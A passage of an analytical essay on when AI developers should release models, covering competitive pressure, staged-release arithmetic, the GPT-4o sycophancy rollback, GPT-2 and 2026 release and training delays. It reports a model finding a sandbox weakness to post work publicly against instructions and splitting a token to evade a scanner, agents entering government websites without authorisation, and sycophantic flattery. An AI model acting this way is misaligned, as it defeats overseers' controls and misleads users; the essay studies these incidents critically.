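Google's recovery is strong evidence that competition does not force a company to release. Google opened Bard to the public nearly four months after ChatGPT, yet by December 2025 Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models in most public rankings and Altman had declared a code red. By the following May, Gemini had 900 million regular users by Google's count.

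Few companies could recover as Google did. It had money, researchers and a search engine that billions of people already used, while a startup that lost its first four months might never catch up. Google also rushed as soon as it saw ChatGPT succeed. Its recovery shows that a rich company can survive a late start, but it doesn't show that careful testing brings no competitive disadvantage.

ChatGPT's record suggests that being first brings a lasting advantage. Windows Central reported that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than Altman feared, so many people seem to have stayed with the chatbot they knew even when a rival ranked higher. A count of Gemini's users doesn't contradict this, because people can use both chatbots and neither report tracked whether individual users switched.

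Delay harms a company most when a product is new and people are choosing one for the first time, as they were in the winter of 2022. Once a company has users, it loses little by waiting a few weeks if they are loyal, and it can win them back if they switch easily. By May 2024 OpenAI had the best-known chatbot in the world, so it had much less to lose from delaying GPT-4o.

### The case for staying in front

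The best argument for giving in to competition is that a careful developer loses influence if it falls behind. It may lose the revenue that pays for computing power and the researchers who want to work on the most advanced models. It would see new dangers later than its rivals, and governments and other companies would have less reason to listen to it. Less careful developers would then decide how the most powerful systems get built. On this view, a company may be right to accept some harm from releasing a model now to prevent much greater harm later.

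Defenders of arms sales make a similar argument. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a claim by British politicians that arming Saudi Arabia can be permissible and even laudable. Such a claim could be right if the alternative supplier were worse. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues also gives this argument some support. In the model, a leader can take full precautions only when it is well ahead, so everyone is safer if the most careful company has the biggest lead.

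But the argument holds only if the company is more careful than its rivals, and nearly every company believes that it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes three cases in which people justified speeding up by their belief that they were better at safety. In one, Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google. These people cannot all have been the most careful, so a company's confidence in itself is poor evidence. Outsiders have to look at what the company does, such as how long it tests and whether it ever delays a launch.

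The delay also has to be long enough to threaten the company's position. Four weeks of extra testing doesn't necessarily put a developer four weeks behind, because it can train its next model in the meantime. The delay sets the company back further if the same engineers have to do both jobs, or if it needs income from each release to pay for the next. An executive could show the staff who object that these conditions apply.

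The high stakes make the argument easy to abuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reckless leader would one day cause a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm. A release that made the disaster one percentage point less likely would prevent 100 units on average, which outweighs the 40 it adds today. Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of a disaster like that, so an executive could claim it for almost any launch.

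A lead over competitors makes people safer only if the company is willing to give up some of it to take precautions. Fortune's sources said OpenAI refused to move the GPT-4o launch date, which suggests the company was unwilling to do this in May 2024.

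## Does early release teach what testing cannot?

Real users often reveal faults that testers miss, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. An executive who overrules a staff objection for that reason also has to show that the company will learn enough from releasing the system now, to this many people, to justify the harm it may do in the meantime.

### When the argument works

Learning from release is a good reason to go ahead if all of these are true:

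- The harm is visible, so complaints, records or news reports will show that something has gone wrong.
- The harm is reversible. The company can withdraw the system, and withdrawing it stops or repairs most of the damage.
- The harm is small at first, so few people suffer before the company finds out.
- Someone is watching for the harm and has the authority to stop the release.
- The company uses what it learns to change the next release.
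- A staged release, which widens access in steps with a chance to stop between them, would not teach the company nearly as much.

OpenAI's best early example of learning from release came from a staged release, in which it limited access at first. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, and it described this as something it could not have learned without real-world use. But for much of that time, developers had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI ended only after it became more confident that it could detect misuse.

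The harm has to be reversible as well as the product, which rules out injuries like those that Bard's diving advice could have caused. The most extreme case is human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the failure. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), from a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. This argument concerns systems far more powerful than GPT-4o, so someone can accept it and still think that releasing today's chatbots is a good way to learn.

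Lessons also have to carry over from one system to the next. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases small changes often. He doubted that this described OpenAI, whose new systems can differ a lot from its old ones.

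### How many users does it take to find a failure?

Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer in each conversation. The company needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such answer, since the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

The table assumes that a full release brings a million conversations a day and that the company leaves the chatbot running for the four more days it needs to fix the fault.

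| Share of users with access | Time to reach 300,000 conversations | Expected failures in that time | Expected failures during the four-day fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 days | 3 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 3 days | 3 | 4 |
| 100% | About 7 hours | 3 | 40 |

The company learns the same thing in each row. With a full release, it learns this about a month sooner than with a 1 percent release, but the chatbot gives about 40 more dangerous answers. That may be worth it if the answers are merely embarrassing, but not if they could kill someone. A company that can withdraw the chatbot within an hour of noticing the failure would expect only about 0.4 further failures even after a full release, so a quick rollback can protect users about as well as a small release.

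A company can also widen access in stages. With access at 1 percent, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would probably show up within seven hours. The company could fix it before moving to 10 percent and looking for rarer failures.

The case for a full release is stronger when the failure is very rare. If it occurs once in 10 million conversations, the company needs 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A full release would provide those in a month, but a 1 percent release would take more than eight years. No ordinary group of testers could find such a failure by chatting, although software might find it if someone already knew what to look for.

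All these figures assume that the company recognises every failure. If it notices only one in ten, it needs ten times as many conversations, and about 30 people will have received a dangerous answer by then instead of three. Monitoring that caught every failure would therefore help the company as much as having ten times as many users, without exposing more people to dangerous answers.

The number of conversations is also the wrong measure of how much a company can learn about harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence. If dependence takes three months to develop, a company may learn more by following a few thousand people for that long than by watching millions for a day.

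### Two economic models

Economists have asked the same question about whole societies and reached conflicting answers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, in which case some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but as time passes without one, society becomes more confident that none will. The probability *μ* that a disaster lies ahead falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*), where *λ* measures how soon a disaster would be expected to strike.

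In their example, the probability of disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. If a disaster happened, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the annual damage would be one to five times what they produce. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, it is best to spread adoption over about 40 years.

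In the model, if the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Slow adoption makes sense because a more powerful technology also does more damage, and when growth is fast, a short delay sacrifices little compared with the gains still to come.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that private firms adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage they cause. Firms may even adopt the technology for the wrong uses first. For example, a social media company could profit from spreading disinformation that would be disastrous for a democracy. This gives outsiders a reason to distrust an executive's judgement about timing even if the executive is honest about the risks.

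The case for waiting depends on the assumption that society learns at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defended this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. They accepted that early use might also teach something, and that this could justify experiments in a few industries.

Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) replies to an earlier version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper by changing its assumption that learning about harm doesn't depend on use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society that uses it, from zero if nobody does to certainty if everyone does. Gans calls this "learning by doing" and the kind in Acemoglu and Lensman's model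 "lab learning".

The following table applies his model to invented numbers. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period if everyone uses it. If it is harmful, it also does damage of 3. Benefits and damage in the second period count for 90 percent as much as those in the first.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period use if nobody can learn | If use reveals harm and society can stop | If use reveals harm but early users can't stop |
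|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Everyone | Everyone | About 59% |
| 35% | Nobody | Everyone | About 46% |
| 40% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |

The 40 percent row contains the best formal argument for early release. In the first period, society expects to lose 0.2, since the benefit is 1 and the expected damage is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. Society then learns whether AI is harmful. If it is, everyone stops using it. If it isn't, which has a 60 percent chance, society gains another 1 in the second period, discounted to 0.9. The expected gain of 0.54 is greater than the loss, so releasing AI is worthwhile even though the expected damage exceeds the benefit at first. If early users can't stop, learning that AI is harmful doesn't help them, and the best choice is to release nothing.

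Gans didn't rank learning from release against learning from testing, but his formulas allow a comparison. Suppose society could spend the first period testing AI in a laboratory instead of using it. At a 40 percent chance of harm, waiting is better if the test would catch the harm at least 72 percent of the time. At 30 percent, immediate release is better than even a perfect test, because AI is expected to do some good right away. These results assume that testing takes up half of the time the model covers, and a delay of a few weeks would give up far less of the benefit.

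Gans's assumption about detection also favours a wide release. In his model, a release to 1 percent of people has a 1 percent chance of revealing the harm, whereas in the chatbot example above it had a 95 percent chance within a month. His assumption suits harms that appear only when a technology is used everywhere. Gans mentions schools, where AI may at first make assessment harder and discourage students, but later give them new ways to learn. Testing AI on a few pupils would not show how schools and students adapt. For an ordinary fault in a chatbot, though, the two models together favour a release that starts small.

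### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it in April 2025, then published an unusually full account of what went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals that reward a model during training. Along with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, but also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

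OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, as did an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users for comparison. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided not to hold back the update because of their impressions alone, and released it because users seemed to like it. It later described this as "the wrong call".

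OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Khaleej Times, suggests a clearer warning. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss this version's sycophancy. OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk for a while, so the two accounts may partly describe the same conversations. The difference matters because a vague feeling is a weak reason to stop a launch, while OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

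The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and many complained immediately. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

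Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly point out that two days of public use settled what weeks of preparation had not. The fault was easy to see, and the company could withdraw the product quickly. But the expert testers had already noticed something wrong, and the A/B test was itself a small staged release. The A/B test didn't reveal the problem because OpenAI measured whether people liked the new version and came back to it, and people like flattery. Measuring the same things with more users would have been just as misleading.

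The full release added public criticism. OpenAI could have got some of that by asking a smaller group what they thought, and it planned to do so in future through an "alpha" phase for volunteers. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. If OpenAI keeps that promise, testers who say a model feels off will have a much better chance of stopping its launch.

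### The harm that the rollback missed

The rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. According to the Times investigation, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback reduced the sycophancy that users were complaining about, but hundreds of millions of people still had a milder form of it.

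The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The withdrawn update was public for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. Adam Raine, for example, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. We can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have had a crisis without a chatbot. But they show how much OpenAI could miss while serving an enormous number of users. It was monitoring conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but wasn't yet searching them for signs of self-harm or distress.

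A much smaller study had already given OpenAI useful evidence. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them. Still, monitoring this small group gave OpenAI a clear reason to look for dependence.

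Some staff had seen the danger even earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". As with Bard's diving advice, an employee had described the problem before the public encountered it.

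OpenAI eventually used what it had learned. GPT-5, released in August 2025, flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking more often. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users disliked the change. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. He said OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. These events show how competition can make a company reluctant to keep applying what it has learned when doing so drives users away, though they don't show that OpenAI removed GPT-5's protections.

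### Was OpenAI too careful with GPT-2?

A company also has to decide what to learn from a release when nothing goes wrong. In 2025, people argued over what to learn from OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model.

In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse. It then released them in order of size. In a paper quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, the company said this left time to analyse risks and "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones". Before the final step, OpenAI said that malicious use of the second-largest version, or a research partner's findings, could change its plans. It released the largest version that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted it couldn't be aware of every threat.

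This was a careful form of iterative deployment, and it had to be, because OpenAI was publishing the model itself, unlike with ChatGPT. Anyone could keep a copy, so OpenAI could not roll back the release.

In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI instead described its handling of the GPT-2 release as "outsized caution", suited to a world in which AGI arrives in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, said this rewrote history. He wrote on X that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and that none of its caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump.

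The records from 2019 mostly support Brundage, since they describe a company releasing models in steps and watching what happened. OpenAI's version also has some support, because Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating them. So GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal, as OpenAI later said, but a company can rehearse for AGI without expecting it to arrive suddenly.

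Brundage was more worried about the future. He thought the statement was setting up a burden of proof where "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". Staff could almost never meet that standard. A company that expects to learn about dangers by releasing a system will usually get the overwhelming evidence after the release, when the objection can no longer prevent anything.

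OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it could reasonably reply that the statement describes how its thinking changed and doesn't set a rule for approving launches. OpenAI wrote in the same document that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", which is the opposite of waiting for overwhelming evidence. It could add that caution has downsides and that a company should learn from false alarms as well as accidents. Clark has since compared forecasting AI risks to investing, where people can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. Willison (2024) quoted the comparison and noted that anyone could by then train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

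That reply is reasonable about GPT-2, which turned out to be fairly harmless. It is less convincing as a reason to be less careful with later models, because OpenAI didn't know the outcome when it made the decision. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi broadly supports iterative deployment but says the concerns look silly only in hindsight. He adds that the approach is good only if a company also uses it "to figure out when to stop". By that test, OpenAI's 2019 release was well designed, since the company had said in advance what might change its plans.

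### Learning without a public release

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company had let some of its employees use. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. It often kept trying when it met a security barrier, whereas older models usually gave up.

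In one case, employees asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on Slack. Under the rules of the public benchmark it was working on, participants were to submit results to GitHub, a code-sharing website, and it followed those rules instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its work publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a password-like token, so it split the token into two pieces and rejoined them later. It stated openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

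OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour, partly because its safety controls checked one action at a time, and each step could look harmless even when the whole sequence wasn't. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

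OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". By its account, most of the conditions for learning from release were present. Someone was watching, few people had access, and the company used what it learned to change the system before more people could use it. The evidence comes only from OpenAI, though, and a replay is an imperfect test because the model doesn't behave the same way every time. In the same month, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the company had not made all of its testing safe.

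Even this small release had an effect that OpenAI couldn't undo. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. A better way to train a small model hurt nobody, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the AI had published someone's private data instead.

The report is good evidence that tests alone are not enough, but it weakens the case for releasing a model to the public in order to learn. OpenAI found serious faults through a small release, then fixed them and checked the fixes before the public could use the model. An executive therefore could not reasonably cite this episode to overrule a request for a smaller release.

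Internal use can't teach a company everything that public use can. OpenAI's employees are well placed to notice a model escaping from its sandbox, but they are a poor sample for learning how criminals will misuse it or how it affects people who are lonely or unwell. Learning about schools, Gans's example, would take many more users still. A company that wants to learn about those harms eventually has to give outsiders access. It can start with volunteers and trusted customers, and it should be able to tell the staff who object what it is looking for and what result would make it stop.

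## When have companies held back, and what did it cost them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed releasing or training models while rivals were close behind, which suggests that companies can hold models back even under competitive pressure. Google's earlier decision to keep LaMDA from the public is weaker evidence, because Google had little to fear from competitors before ChatGPT. The table lists the main cases.

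| What the company held back | Length of delay | Stated reason | Had staff objected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Claude chatbot, 2022 | Most of a year | Fear of speeding up AI development | No objection reported |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, 2026 | Four months | The models' skill at hacking | No objection reported |
| Some of OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | Two employees had warned about monitoring months earlier |
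| Training of OpenAI's most advanced models, September 2026 | Less than eight weeks | AI agents exceeding their instructions | No objection to this training reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Seven weeks, until its replacement came out | Trouble staying within its instructions | Yes |
| Training of Anthropic's next flagship, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | Some staff had wider doubts about safety |

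### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It used the model for safety research and didn't offer it to customers until March 2023. Anthropic said that month that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI, and was releasing Claude because the gap between its model and what the public could already use had narrowed.

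Anthropic had kept Claude private to avoid pushing the technology forward. Once ChatGPT had done that, keeping Claude private achieved much less, so the competitive-pressure argument for releasing it holds up. The same argument would not have justified releasing Claude despite a warning about a fault in the model itself.

Nobody knows how many of ChatGPT's users Anthropic would have won by releasing a chatbot first. Starting late might have ruined a startup like Anthropic, but it raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its survival doesn't show that startups in general can safely wait, since few people would have heard of a company that waited and failed.

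### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. The model could find unknown weaknesses in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic offered it only to organisations working on cyber defence, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. Thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compared this with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and thought Anthropic had a stronger reason for holding back, because it could point to actual bugs while OpenAI hadn't known what harm to expect.

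The delay began before the announcement. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports a 21 October post in which Amodei said Anthropic first had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He was defending the company against a critic who doubted its commitment to safety, and he listed nine decisions that he said had cost it commercially. He wrote of this one that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

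According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei also said that many companies had used the four months to strengthen their defences, but he put no figure on the lost revenue or the avoided risk. In June the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with strict safeguards, while a less restricted version still went only to selected partners.

Anthropic's revenue doesn't show what holding back cost the company either. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts growth at 145 percent in the second quarter and 45 percent in the third. Together, these figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third.

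Revenue more than doubled in a quarter when most customers couldn't use Mythos, Anthropic's best model, and growth slowed after they could. The delay may still have cost Anthropic revenue, which might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the third-quarter slowdown to other things, including unpopular versions of Claude Opus and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

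R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. Days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using their plans with some outside tools, and an executive had explained that the company had to manage its capacity. Its chatbot had been up 98.73 percent of the time over the previous 90 days, which means about 27 hours of downtime. A company already short of computing power gives up less revenue by withholding a model that needs a lot of it.

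Anthropic could also wait because it was ahead. By its own figures, Mythos Preview solved 78 percent of the problems in a hard programming test, while the best rival model listed solved 58 percent. As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a big lead made it easier to take precautions. The case is much weaker evidence of what a company can do when it is level with its rivals or behind them.

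The defenders' head start did not last long. By October, Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. An unauthorised group had also got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post by a software developer who is sceptical of AI companies' warnings.

### OpenAI's pauses

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it stopped training its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over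 security concerns* (2026). As of 17 November, it had recently resumed training after cutting the models off from the internet (Bloomberg, 2026).

Both pauses followed incidents that had become public. When two employees had earlier raised concerns about monitoring, executives answered that they needed to keep to the release schedule, but after the attack OpenAI paused for two weeks. It evidently could have changed its schedule sooner, though that might have been harder to justify to investors and customers than slowing down after a scandal.

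The August pause did not visibly weaken OpenAI. In thezvi's judgement, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, which included all of the pause.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in response to concerns its researchers raised before the release. It announced the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI wanted it to be better at staying within what users had authorised and at telling them what it had done. The Associated Press did not say who made the decision.

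OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. They could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

OpenAI told customers that GPT-6.2 made better slides and spreadsheets and followed their directions more closely. Bloomberg's report gives no test results on whether the model still exceeds its authority, the fault that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI released the model two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing could be a coincidence, but if Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI had timed GPT-4o's release for the day before Google's conference.

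The most likely sign of a cost is in OpenAI's fundraising. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from a reported target of about $1.4 trillion in late September. Investors may have valued the company less because of its pauses, or because of the incidents that led to them. But estimates of Anthropic's value had also fallen, from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion by late October. Yeni Şafak links that fall to slower growth and cheap competition. OpenAI has published no estimate of the sales it lost.

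### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a large language model, when the model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said no particular incident had led to the delay. He wanted to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

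Anthropic used the pause to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to work such as safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also moved sensitive models to isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time.

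Tech Trenches believes this is the same delay that Anthropic had already disclosed to investors in October. If so, Mills's report of staff doubts about safety can't have caused it, because the report appeared only six days before the announcement. Nobody has reported whether staff had privately pressed for the delay.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks even larger given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 produced about as much progress as twelve weeks in 2025. But a delay sets a company back only relative to rivals that keep working, and OpenAI had just lost several weeks of its own.

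Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, forcing funds that track them to buy the shares. The prospectus had also already disclosed a delay. The rise therefore can't show that investors approved of waiting, though it suggests they did not expect a six-week delay to ruin the company.

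### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its technology from theft, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It disclosed this in its prospectus, the description of its business and risks that a company must publish to sell shares to the public. The prospectus is the fullest statement from an AI developer of how it thinks delay could hurt its business. In it, Anthropic also warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to companies without similar constraints.

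Release timing matters to Anthropic because new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, according to an earlier draft of its IPO filing. The company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

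The 80 percent figure shows that customers move to new models quickly, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because many of them may be moving from an older Claude to a newer one. If Anthropic released the newer one six weeks late, those customers could keep paying for the older one. Delay costs Anthropic most when customers leave for another company. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many of its largest customers have no long contracts and can cut back or stop buying. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two of them.

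Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay regardless of how business goes. That makes a long delay dangerous, but a short one less so, because the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

Lawyers put every plausible risk in a prospectus, so Anthropic's warning that delay could hurt its business is not an estimate of how much it would. Anthropic also told investors that it believed the market would reward safe and reliable AI, and that returns on its safety spending were unclear. These statements are consistent with almost any cost. thezvi's close reading may be more useful for judging the competitive-pressure argument. It found that Anthropic does not intend to slow AI development by itself and thinks the rest of the industry has to join in. However, Anthropic had already delayed one training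 run without the rest of the industry.

### How much did the companies give up?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the autumn of 2026, and each risked less because the other did too. Google, a strong competitor, did not slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to regulation. Google says the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. There are no figures yet on whether OpenAI or Anthropic lost customers to Google as a result.

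A developer can still benefit from a model it withholds from the public. In August, Anthropic reported having a stronger model, called Model 2, that it had no current plans to release externally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought Anthropic could reach AGI first if others slowed down while it continued internally. A company that uses a withheld model to speed up its own research gives up sales but may keep its full technical lead. The delayed training run is therefore a better test than the decision about Model 2, because Anthropic itself went without the new model.

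Customers, meanwhile, lost very little. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called on the industry to slow down, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic said of Opus 5.5 that Amodei's call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, not the models it was selling. The distinction is reasonable, but it exempted everything that was earning Anthropic money at the time.

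Outsiders can't check the delay, because Anthropic chose the original November date and will decide when the security work is good enough to start. Tech Trenches still accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It objects to the timing of Anthropic's warnings, which kept coming near a product launch or a fundraising. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, similarly told the BBC in September that some of the alarm from inside the companies might be "PR and marketing" before their share sales.

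A delay can cost a company money even if it is also good publicity. Amodei claims to have repeatedly given up revenue or parts of Anthropic's lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

### Do calls to slow down protect the leaders?

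Some critics think these companies want a slowdown because it would protect them from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", or shaping an industry's rules to suit one's own company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made a similar argument about Amodei's November proposals for a law. He said large developers can afford many lawyers, and would end up writing the rules and shutting everyone else out.

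Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, rejected Sacks's accusation and judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe their warnings. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, offers a different defence, arguing that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. Amodei says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and that only a law can make every developer comply. OpenAI argues for common rules on the grounds that a careful company would otherwise lose out to careless ones.

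Even a rule proposed in good faith can be too expensive for small companies. Amodei's rules would cover only developers at or near the frontier, but a startup trying to get there would face the same costs with far less money. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and critics said the bill would override some stricter state laws. After the backlash, Anthropic promised to revise it.

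All of this is a stronger argument against the laws the companies propose than against their own delays. When Anthropic postpones its training run, it gives smaller rivals six weeks to catch up, so the delay is hard to explain as an attempt to keep them out.

### How long could they wait?

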